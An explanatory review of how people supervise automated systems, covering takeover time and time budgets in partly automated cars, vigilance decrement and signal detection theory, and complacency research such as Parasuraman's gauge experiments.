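# Takeover reaction time and vigilance limits of people supervising automation

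## Supervisors, automated systems and the stages of a takeover

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots using autopilot, control-room operators in power stations and chemical plants, and drivers of cars that steer and brake themselves all work this way. Some supervisors give the machine one instruction at a time and wait for the result. Others watch a process that runs on its own. Their work is hardest when the machine fails or meets a situation it cannot handle, and they must notice the problem, take control and correct it, sometimes within seconds. Researchers call this change of control a takeover. An intervention is any act by which a supervisor stops, overrides or corrects an automated system.

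### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why takeovers go badly is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants. She pointed out that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave people to check that the automation works and take over when it does not. She argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few control movements, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Manual skill decays without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a reliable plant may handle the controls like a novice when expert control is needed. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might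 come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden fault doesn't have that time and must act on whatever a quick look reveals.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's vigilance studies, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a controller keeps compensating for a slow drift, the readings stay steady and the operator sees no trend until the drift is beyond control.

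She also saw a logical problem underlying the practical ones. A plant's owners install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot redo the computer's work in real time, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's experiments, and it mostly concerns trained staff in plants where a fault may leave several minutes to think. She wrote that a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Partly automated cars are hard to reconcile with that rule, because few ordinary motorists ever practise on a simulator and a motorway emergency is often over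 in seconds.

### Who watches the road

How much a driver has to supervise depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). For takeovers, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3.

In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout. SAE (2021) tells drivers they must "constantly supervise" such features and steer, brake or accelerate as needed. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the public-education campaign PAVE, states that a person is driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems also leaves responsibility with the driver.

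In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself in set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when asked. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) groups Levels 3 to 5 as systems that perform the complete driving task. Cars with Level 3 systems are already on sale, and *Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot as examples. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car performs the driving task on motorway-type roads. It began as a traffic-jam rule, for speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane. A later version allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes, according to *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW.

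The two levels also differ in whether the driver can count on an alarm. According to ISO's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a system at Level 3 or above must recognise all its own limits and issue a takeover request, the signal that asks the person to resume control. A Level 2 driver may meet a silent failure, a fault or limit of the automation that comes with no alarm, and so has to detect the failure as well as respond to it. In ISO's example, a car in a construction zone follows invalid lane markings until the driver notices and overrides the steering.

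This formal division has an exception for faults outside the automation. If a tyre goes flat or the steering breaks, a Level 3 system may not issue a takeover request, and the driver has to notice the fault from how the car feels.

A Level 2 system may switch off as soon as it issues a takeover request, whereas a Level 3 system normally keeps driving for a while. ISO's *Road vehicles* report, Part 2 (2020), describes how a Level 3 car may stop itself in a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver still does nothing.

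Regulators are still deciding what to require of the person in the seat. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, a motoring federation, asked for a transparent definition of the "fallback user" and warned against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems.

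### One takeover, step by step

A Level 3 car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway while its driver reads a magazine. A lorry doing 20 m/s pulls into the lane 50 m ahead, closer than the system can handle. The system has reached its limit before the driver knows anything about it.

Researchers start timing when the car issues a takeover request, such as a chime and a flashing symbol. The driver looks back at the road, returns their hands to the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. These actions do not yet show that the driver has understood the situation. Cao, Zhou and colleagues call this early phase orientation in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. During this phase, drivers shift their attention and gather information, and their first movements are intuitive, made without full awareness of the situation.

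Then the driver decides what to do and presses the brake or turns the wheel to change lanes. This first deliberate input matters most for timing. The manoeuvre follows, then a period when the driver is in control but may still drive less well than usual. ISO's first edition of the *Road vehicles* report (2018) calls this last period the control stabilisation phase and cautions that its beginning is hard to pin down because the transition from the intervention is gradual.

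When a Level 2 car fails silently, the same sequence happens without the chime. The later steps can begin only after the driver sees the lorry and realises that the car is not going to brake. In these cases, researchers measure reaction time from the critical event.

### Where the clock stops

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the person's first deliberate control input. Most of the difficulty in measuring it comes from identifying the end point.

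The common definition of takeover time, which Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) trace to ISO 21959:2020 in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, is the interval from the start of the request to the start of manual driving. They found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some end the interval at the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as putting hands on the wheel or pressing the button that activates manual driving. Others end it at a meaningful steering or braking input, usually a steering-wheel angle above 2° or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues chose the later point, partly because earlier experiments had found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready barely varies between situations. Getting ready may be mostly reflex. If so, a study that measures only the time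 to physical readiness will miss much of what makes one takeover harder than another.

For takeover time, ISO uses the term "significant driver intervention", which usually covers both the main controls and deactivation switches. FAME's *Takeover time* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, also accepts switches. This is partly reasonable, because on a Level 3 car that keeps driving after the request, a button press may be how the driver takes control. But a driver who presses a button and then hesitates gets the same takeover time as one who presses it and brakes.

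Cao and colleagues went through 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers and counted what each had timed. Some papers used several measures.

| What stops the clock | Papers |
|---|---|
| First fixation on the road | 6 |
| Hand back on the wheel or foot back on the pedal | 14 |
| Driver switches the automation off, by button, pedal or wheel | 30 |
| First manoeuvre, at a threshold the researchers set | 25 |

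Even the papers that timed the first manoeuvre used different thresholds. Cao and colleagues list ten end points, with steering angles from 0.25° to 10° and brake positions from 0.036% to 10%. If a driver turns the wheel at a steady 10° per second, the wheel reaches the smallest steering threshold after 0.025 s and the largest after 1 s. The choice of threshold can therefore change the measured takeover time by almost a second, which is large compared with the average of 2.72 s that Liang and colleagues report for the literature.

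### How much time there is

Takeover time is what the driver uses. The time budget is what the driver gets: the time between the takeover request and the moment the system reaches its limit or a collision would occur. Where the danger is a vehicle ahead, researchers usually work with time to collision, which is the gap to that vehicle divided by the closing speed. The car in the example is 50 m behind the lorry and closing at 30 − 20 = 10 m/s, so

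time to collision = 50 m ÷ 10 m/s = 5 s.

If the car issues its request at that moment, the time budget is also 5 s. The time budget and the time to collision differ when the limit is something other than a collision, such as the end of the road on which the system can operate. Cao and colleagues note that the calculation holds only if both vehicles keep the same speed throughout. If the lorry brakes, the driver has less than 5 s. If the gap is not closing, researchers cannot compute a time to collision and may instead use the time until the car would cross a lane boundary.

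Those 5 s have to cover the manoeuvre as well as the takeover. A driver whose first deliberate input comes after 3 s has used up 30 m of the gap. To lose 10 m/s of closing speed in the remaining 20 m, the car must slow by 10² ÷ (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking. An input after 4 s leaves 10 m and requires 5 m/s². An input after 4.5 s requires twice that, 10 m/s², which is about the most that tyres can manage on dry asphalt.

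For this reason, some researchers end the time budget earlier. Mostafavi and colleagues define it as the time until the driver must intervene for safe operation. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², the driver must start braking when the gap is down to about 6 m, so the budget in the example shrinks from 5 s to about 4.4 s. Anyone comparing time budgets across studies has to check which definition each one used.

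Takeover timing also matters to AI systems, because some of them train on the moments when people step in. They treat an intervention as evidence that the machine was doing something the person did not want. Mostafavi and colleagues are developing a related but more modest system for Level 3 cars. It would store past takeovers and reuse the time budget from a similar case. If the new takeover went badly, it would correct that budget by adding the difference between the new driver's takeover time and the old one's. With a stored time of 3 s and a new time of 4 s, an 8 s budget would become 9 s. If one takeover had been timed to the first touch of the wheel and the other to a 2° turn, part of the correction would come from the difference in measurement. Delay is a problem even with perfect timing. At 30 m/s, an intervention that comes 3 s after the trouble began happens 90 m further down the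 road, and a supervisor who never notices the trouble leaves no intervention to learn from.

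## Why people miss more failures the longer they watch

Supervisors have to notice that something is wrong before they can take over, and people get worse at noticing the longer they watch. They detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The first experiments to measure it grew out of a wartime problem, and Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on visual attention from them.

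### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why Royal Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar sets, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He replaced the radar with a simpler display, a 6-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one every second. Observers had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps. The pointer then went back to moving normally, so an observer who missed a jump had no second chance to see it.

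Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detections dropped steeply over roughly the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour watch. Observers who took the break recovered fully.

Mackworth also gave two groups a second job during a two-hour watch. One group waited for instructions by telephone and got a single call, after an hour, encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their overall performance worse, but their detections rose sharply when it came. The other group had a second display on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

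In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the telephone call as an interruption that worked like a break. They also report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement by telling observers how well they were doing, but that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The call slightly complicates this finding because its message was itself an exhortation. The danger-zone warning, a cleaner test of exhortation, did not help.

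It is hard to give a real supervisor feedback, because someone has to know which signals they missed. In a partly automated car nobody does, and a system that could detect the missed failure could have raised an alarm in the first place. Breaks are more practical and can be short. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers watched a clock like Mackworth's and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, over time they detected fewer clock signals and reacted more slowly to the light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. But a driver on a motorway cannot stop watching for 30 seconds unless someone or something else takes over.

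### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

An observer who reports fewer signals after an hour may be seeing them less clearly, or may have become less willing to report doubtful ones. Researchers began to separate these possibilities in the early 1960s with signal detection theory. To use it, they have to count both hits (signals correctly reported) and false alarms (reports of signals that aren't there).

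Signal detection theory treats each look at a display as giving the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. The amount varies from look to look because perception is noisy. It follows a bell curve for harmless events and another bell curve, shifted towards stronger evidence, for real signals. In the simplest version of the theory, the two curves have the same width. The observer sets a cut-off and reports a signal whenever the evidence passes it.

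Sensitivity, or d-prime (d′), is how well an observer can tell signals from non-signals, apart from any readiness to say "signal". It is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how much evidence an observer demands before reporting a signal. A criterion of 0 sits halfway between the peaks, and a positive one means that the observer is reluctant to report. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate,

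d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0.

A driver who reports 90% of real hazards and wrongly reports 5% of harmless events has z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.05) = −1.645, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. Suppose that after half an hour the driver can still tell hazards from harmless events equally well, so d′ is unchanged, but has become more cautious about reporting them, and c has risen to 0.77. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c = 0.69, a hit rate of 76%, and z(F) = −d′/2 − c = −2.23, a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. The change in c alone raises the share of hazards missed from 10% to 24%.

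A fall in sensitivity could produce the same 76% hit rate. If c stayed at 0.18, d′ would have to drop to 1.78, and false alarms would rise to 14%. Lapses could also explain it. A lapse is a moment when the observer fails to respond however strong the signal is, perhaps because their eyes are shut or their mind is elsewhere. A driver who lapses 15.6% of the time and is otherwise unchanged will report 76% of hazards and make slightly fewer false alarms, because they respond to nothing during a lapse.

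| What changed | Hits | False alarms | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of watch) | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Stricter criterion | 76% | 1.3% | 2.93 | 0.77 |
| Lower sensitivity | 76% | 14% | 1.78 | 0.18 |
| Lapses, 15.6% of the time | 76% | 4.2% | 2.43 | 0.51 |

Much of the trouble that followed comes from the case in the last row. The lapsing driver can tell hazards from harmless events as well as ever and has not changed their criterion, but a researcher who put that driver's hits and false alarms into the formulas would conclude that sensitivity had fallen and the criterion had become stricter.

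The right remedy depends on why the driver missed the failure. A driver with a strict criterion has half-noticed a lorry and is waiting to be sure, so clearer evidence would help. A larger or brighter symbol on the same display does little for a driver whose attention has lapsed and who is not taking in the display at all. A system that learns from interventions may also wrongly record a lapse as approval.

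### The dispute over what declines

Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to vigilance, they have disagreed about whether observers miss more signals because they become stricter about reporting them or because they become less able to detect them. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become stricter during a watch, but Klein and Feltmate point out that this was an awkward demonstration because hits did not fall in that study. In the same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell as observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for occasional pauses. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, surveyed the following decade's work and found that the criterion for reporting a signal consistently rose. Sensitivity fell less often, and the statistically significant falls were around 20%.

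Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, some listeners tried to detect a tone that was slightly louder than usual, while others tried to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, at either 15 or 30 events a minute. Sensitivity declined only for the louder-tone task at 30 events a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all the conditions, which suggests that every group became stricter about reporting a signal.

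See and colleagues then widened the claim in a 1995 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. They measured how far sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of each watch. The great majority of conditions showed a decline, and the average effect size was 0.71. Seven conditions with slow events and no memory comparison, which Parasuraman's rule would have exempted, averaged 0.91. See and colleagues concluded that people do become less able to tell signals from non-signals in a wide variety of tasks.

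See and colleagues calculated the figure of 0.71 by dividing each fall in sensitivity by the error variation for the effect of time. In studies that follow the same observers throughout, this variation is usually smaller than the differences between people. An effect of 0.71 therefore indicates a consistent decline, but it does not translate directly into the number of extra signals people missed.

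Observers in vigilance studies make very few false alarms, often none. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why this makes it hard to tell lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms. But if false alarms are already near zero, only hits can fall noticeably, which looks like lost sensitivity.

An observer who becomes more cautious can appear to have become less sensitive. Suppose an observer has a constant sensitivity (d′) of 4 and sees 300 harmless events in ten minutes. When their response criterion (c), which rises with caution, is 0.7, they report 90% of signals and make about one false alarm. If c later rises to 1.3, they report 76% of signals, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.14, so the researcher will usually count none. The formula for d′ cannot handle a rate of exactly zero,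 so researchers commonly substitute half an event, or a rate of 1 in 600. The measured d′ is then about 3.6, roughly 10% below its true value.

Thomson and colleagues used this point to challenge the sensitivity account and tested it with words. Observers had to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named common objects, which are hard to mistake for animals. For the other group, some of the other words were lures that people could mistake for targets. These named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When Thomson and colleagues pooled all the responses, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the shift in criterion remained. They concluded that the usual sensitivity explanation has "little basis in empirical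 fact".

Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural problems. Klein and Feltmate largely agree, because Thomson and colleagues left out much of the earlier literature and criticized "modern" tasks, which tend to be short and easy. Some older experiments, including J. Mackworth and Taylor's, produced many false alarms and still found a loss of sensitivity. The challenge therefore weakens the evidence from tasks with few false alarms, which are common, but does not refute the rest.

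Both sides were arguing about sensitivity and criterion, although Jerison and Pickett had suggested in 1963 that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. McCarley and Yamani measured these lapses by varying the strength of the signals and plotting how often people reported a signal at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion for reporting a signal shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its maximum, because a lapsing observer misses some of even the strongest signals. They compared curves from early and late in a watch and found evidence of all three changes.

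That result has not held up completely. Another group applied the same method to data from a large experiment that had originally shown a highly significant loss of sensitivity, and found evidence of lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using fitted curves have found only the criterion shift and the lapses to be robust. Klein and Feltmate, who had helped to report a small but significant fall in sensitivity (from 0.905 to 0.886 on the A′ scale, where 1 is perfect discrimination), now treat such findings with caution. They still reject the idea that sensitivity never declines, and want researchers to repeat the older task comparisons with methods that avoid these artefacts.

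On this evidence, a supervisor well into a watch probably needs stronger signs of a failure before responding than at the start, and sometimes is not paying attention at all. It is unclear whether they also become worse at perceiving failures, and the answer may depend on the task.

### Forty minutes in an automated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people ride in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for road hazards. As the drive went on, the drivers reacted more slowly and detected fewer hazards. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also found the work demanding and distressing.

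The follow-up tested what made the task hard. Sixty licensed drivers, mostly students aged about 20, sat in a simulator while a partly automated car held its lane at 60 mph (about 97 km/h) on a straight rural road in fog. Most of the cars at the intersections had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out 38 cm into the driver's lane, and the automation could not detect those. The driver had to press a button on the steering wheel for each dangerous car and ignore the others. Each stopped car was visible for 325 milliseconds.

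The researchers made stopped cars appear every two or every four seconds, either alternating between the left and right sides of the road or on a random side. Each of the four combinations had 15 drivers.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that even in the first ten minutes, the best group detected only about 88% of the dangerous cars. Drivers did worse when the cars came faster and when the side was unpredictable. Between the first and last ten minutes, detection fell by 20% in the hardest condition and by 6% in the easiest. (Rice University gives a range of 7% to 21%.) Nearly all of the loss came between the first and second ten-minute periods, and detection did not change significantly after that. Mackworth's curve has the same steep early drop followed by a plateau, but over a longer timescale.

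Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton favoured the overload account of the vigilance decrement, in which watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than people can recover it. They based this on their findings that harder conditions lowered detection and that drivers reported high workload and rising distress. The overload account predicts that extra demands will make detection worse, whereas the competing account, in which people disengage because watching is dull, predicts that giving them more to do will help. Sensitivity also fell in the study, which vigilance researchers have often taken as a sign of exhausted attention.

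The fall in detection is well supported, but its cause is much less certain. If watching exhausts attention, detection should have fallen faster in the harder conditions. On average it did, but the differences were not statistically significant, possibly because the groups were small. *Boring and Demanding*, a study of partly automated driving, suggests that adding a driving-related secondary task may reduce the decline, which is easier to explain if drivers have too little to do.

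The sensitivity finding has the problem that Thomson and colleagues identified. Drivers made no false alarms in about 11% of the measurements, so the researchers had to substitute small values. They also measured sensitivity with A′, and simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe show that A′ can fall when only the criterion has moved. The criterion did become stricter as the drive went on, and it changed more than sensitivity did.

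The practice drive may explain part of that. Dangerous cars made up 10% of the stopped cars in practice and 5.33% in the main drive, so people may have expected too many at first and then adjusted. The researchers acknowledged this but argued that it could not explain the loss of sensitivity. If a stricter criterion can lower A′ by itself, though, the adjustment could explain at least some of that loss.

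### How much rarer real failures are

Drivers in this follow-up met 48 or 96 dangerous cars an hour, and Mackworth's observers saw about 36 signals an hour. Someone supervising a reliable machine may work for days without seeing a failure. Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect more misses in that case. If p is the proportion of events that are signals, and a miss costs the same as a false alarm, the criterion that produces the fewest errors overall is

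c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

For a driver with a d′ of 2.93 and one hazard in every ten events, this gives a criterion of 0.75, close to the stricter one in the example above. For one hazard in 10,000 events, it gives 3.14, and a driver who used that criterion would report about 5% of the hazards. That criterion minimizes total mistakes because events without a hazard are so common that a looser one would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses.

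A real driver should give misses more weight than false alarms, since a crash is far worse than a needless touch of the brake. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0 and the driver catches about 93% of hazards. They also intervene in about 7% of harmless events, which is roughly 700 needless interventions for each real one. Few people would drive like that, and those who did would get little benefit from the automation. These figures assume that the driver gets only one brief look. The trade-off is less severe when the hazard is easier to recognise, such as a stationary lorry in clear weather rather than a car glimpsed in fog.

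Experiments with road videos suggest that people miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rarer. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, observers watched short dashcam clips and said whether they had seen something hazardous. Their miss rate was more than twice as high when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did, and it rose further as hazards became rarer, down to 1% of clips. Letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. Observers answered after each short clip, so the effect came from rarity and did not require a long watch. People supervising reliable automation face both rare failures and long watches.

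Laboratory monitoring differs from real monitoring in other ways, some of which make it easier. In the follow-up, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton took away participants' phones and watches and told them exactly what to look for. Drivers on the road have distractions and may not know what a failure will look like. They also tend to check less often once they trust the system, which is called complacency and is a separate problem from the vigilance decrement.

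Other differences make the laboratory tests harder than driving. Few drivers have to judge a stopped car every two seconds, and most signals in these experiments vanish almost at once. Broadbent concluded in his 1971 review that detections do not decline when the signal stays until someone notices it. Many road hazards stay in view in this way. The lorry 50 m ahead in the earlier example does not disappear after a third of a second, and it looks larger as the car approaches.

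Realistic vigilance tasks are hard to analyse because they produce few false alarms, and researchers need a good number to measure sensitivity properly. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest a task that could be adjusted to produce more. Observers watch a stream of pictures that each last 800 milliseconds and respond to the few that last 1,120. Performance drops within three minutes, so researchers can repeat the test several times in a session. Jerison had objected decades earlier to changing the task in this way. He argued that real observers make few false alarms, and that pushing people to make more could remove the features that made the task a good model of watching.

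For drivers, the more useful measure may be how late they notice a hazard that stays in view. Reactions slowed in both the 2018 drives and the early laboratory work. In the earlier example, the car closes on the lorry at 10 m/s, so a driver who notices it one second later loses another 10 m of the 50 m gap before starting to respond.

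## How reliable automation draws attention away

A supervisor can be wide awake and still miss a failure because they were looking at something else. People who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to look at it less and turn their attention to whatever seems to need it more. Researchers call this complacency when people check the system less often than its actual risk of failure warrants. Much of the argument about complacency is over how to compare the amount of checking people do with the amount the risk warrants.

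### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, who had studied when sensitivity falls, also ran the first experiments to show complacency in people's performance. In the two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulator on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

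Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window while using a set of pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also had to watch four gauges, which the computer mostly did for them. When a pointer shifted off centre, the computer normally lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

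Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. At high reliability the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) and left two for the participant. At low reliability it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. Reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others.

In the first block the two groups did about equally well. In every later block, the group with alternating reliability caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed, and from the fifth block on it caught more than 80% of them. The constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

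Both groups met the same number of missed faults on average, so more practice with failures in one group cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggested that people who repeatedly see a device behave the same way form a view of it early and stop revising it. Another possible explanation is that people sensibly check a machine more often when its reliability keeps changing, because each look helps them judge how far to trust it for the next few minutes.

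The second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people detected the computer's misses very efficiently, and changes in its reliability made no difference. So the participants in the first experiment could see the faults, but their attention was on the other two tasks. The researchers had told them to concentrate on those tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed.

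### How often should a supervisor look?

People automate tasks partly so that they can attend to other things, and they would lose that benefit if they watched the automation constantly. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, automating one of the three tasks improved people's performance on others, although the gain shrank with practice.

A small calculation shows how the best checking rate depends on reliability. Suppose that a failure stays in place until the supervisor finds it. Each look costs *k* seconds of other work, failures arrive at a rate of *f* per second, and every second that a failure goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing *d* seconds of work. Someone who looks every *T* seconds spends *k/T* on looking. A failure waits *T*/2 on average before they find it, which costs *f* × *d* × *T*/2. The total is smallest when

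T = √(2k ÷ (f × d)).

If each look takes 2 seconds, the machine fails once an hour, and *d* is 10, the best interval between looks is about 38 seconds. If the machine improves and fails only once in a hundred hours, the best interval becomes ten times as long, a little over six minutes, and a failure goes unnoticed for about three minutes on average. A supervisor who checks at that interval has done nothing wrong, but will appear to have performed terribly in any study or inquiry that counts only how long the failure lasted.

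Much of the research on complacency is open to the objection that a missed failure does not prove someone checked too little, because a person who checks at the best possible rate will also miss some. The researcher has to work out that rate and then show that people fall below it. In the gauge experiment, a fault vanished after ten seconds, so somebody who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught about half of the faults the computer missed. Whether that rate was too low depends on how serious a missed fault was compared with a lapse on the joystick, which the participants were not told.

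One result of the experiment counts against the view that people were simply being rational. The computer left 3.5 times as many faults to participants with constant low reliability as to those with constant high reliability. According to the formula, the low-reliability group should have looked almost twice as often (√3.5 is 1.9). Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between the two groups. But with 24 people split into four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also measured detections and response times, not where people looked, so the data don't directly show how often people checked.

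In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake that people make with imperfect decision aids. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid did not prompt them. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. They were equally pessimistic about preventing automation bias through training or instructions.

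Their conclusion about practice fits the calculation above fairly well. Practice with a reliable machine mostly teaches people, correctly, that it is reliable, and so they stop watching it.

### More automation, worse failures

The gauge experiment varied how often the machine failed, but designers also choose how much of the job it does. One common scheme divides the work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision warning automates the first two stages, while a car that brakes and steers itself also automates the last two.

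In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower performance rank) to +1 (more automation always goes with a higher one).

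| What rose or fell with more automation | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

One meta-analysis found that more automation helped in routine operation but hurt when people had to take back control. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. No intermediate degree of automation gave the benefits without the harm. The harm seemed greatest when automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that made this change, the average rank correlation (tau) between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The paper recommends keeping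 people involved in deciding and acting where a return to manual control is a serious concern.

The figure of −0.90 usually gets too much weight, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1.00. Tau is also based on ranks, so it doesn't measure how many extra seconds or errors a breakdown would cause. A tau of −1 can describe a trivial loss if the loss is consistent and statistically significant. Most of the participants were also students doing simplified tasks.

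Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems. They argue that a power station differs in kind from a laboratory task and behaves in ways its designers cannot foresee, and they would rather derive design principles from observation in realistic settings. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the averages from these experiments as forecasts for a particular plant or car. The general pattern, in which automation improves routine work but worsens recovery when it fails, is harder to dismiss, because Bainbridge had argued for it on quite different grounds 30 years earlier.

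### Where drivers look when the car steers

Drivers using partial automation have to watch the road throughout, but they still look away. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. With partial automation engaged, drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do other things, such as use a phone or the touchscreen.

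Results differ a good deal between the individual studies. Some found that drivers glanced at the road less and at the touchscreen more during automated driving. In one, glances at the touchscreen lasted slightly longer but the total time spent looking away did not rise, and another found that drivers concentrated their gaze on the road equally with and without automation. Vasta and Biondi left out studies of training programmes and novel systems. They also left out any study that offered a side task only during automated driving, which would itself have made drivers look away more in that mode. Their search ended in May 2024, so the review doesn't cover drivers of the newest cars.

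Mental workload did not change between manual and partly automated driving. That is odd if automation frees attention that drivers then spend elsewhere. Drivers may fill the spare capacity until they are about as busy as before, or supervising the car may take as much effort as driving it. Opposite effects on very different measures, from heart rate to questionnaires, may also cancel out. An average difference close to zero can't show which explanation is right.

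Side activities seem to reduce drivers' awareness more than automation alone does. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and with highly automated driving. When drivers did other things, they knew less about the situation around them under either kind of automation than when driving manually. Highly automated driving gives people much more opportunity to do other things.

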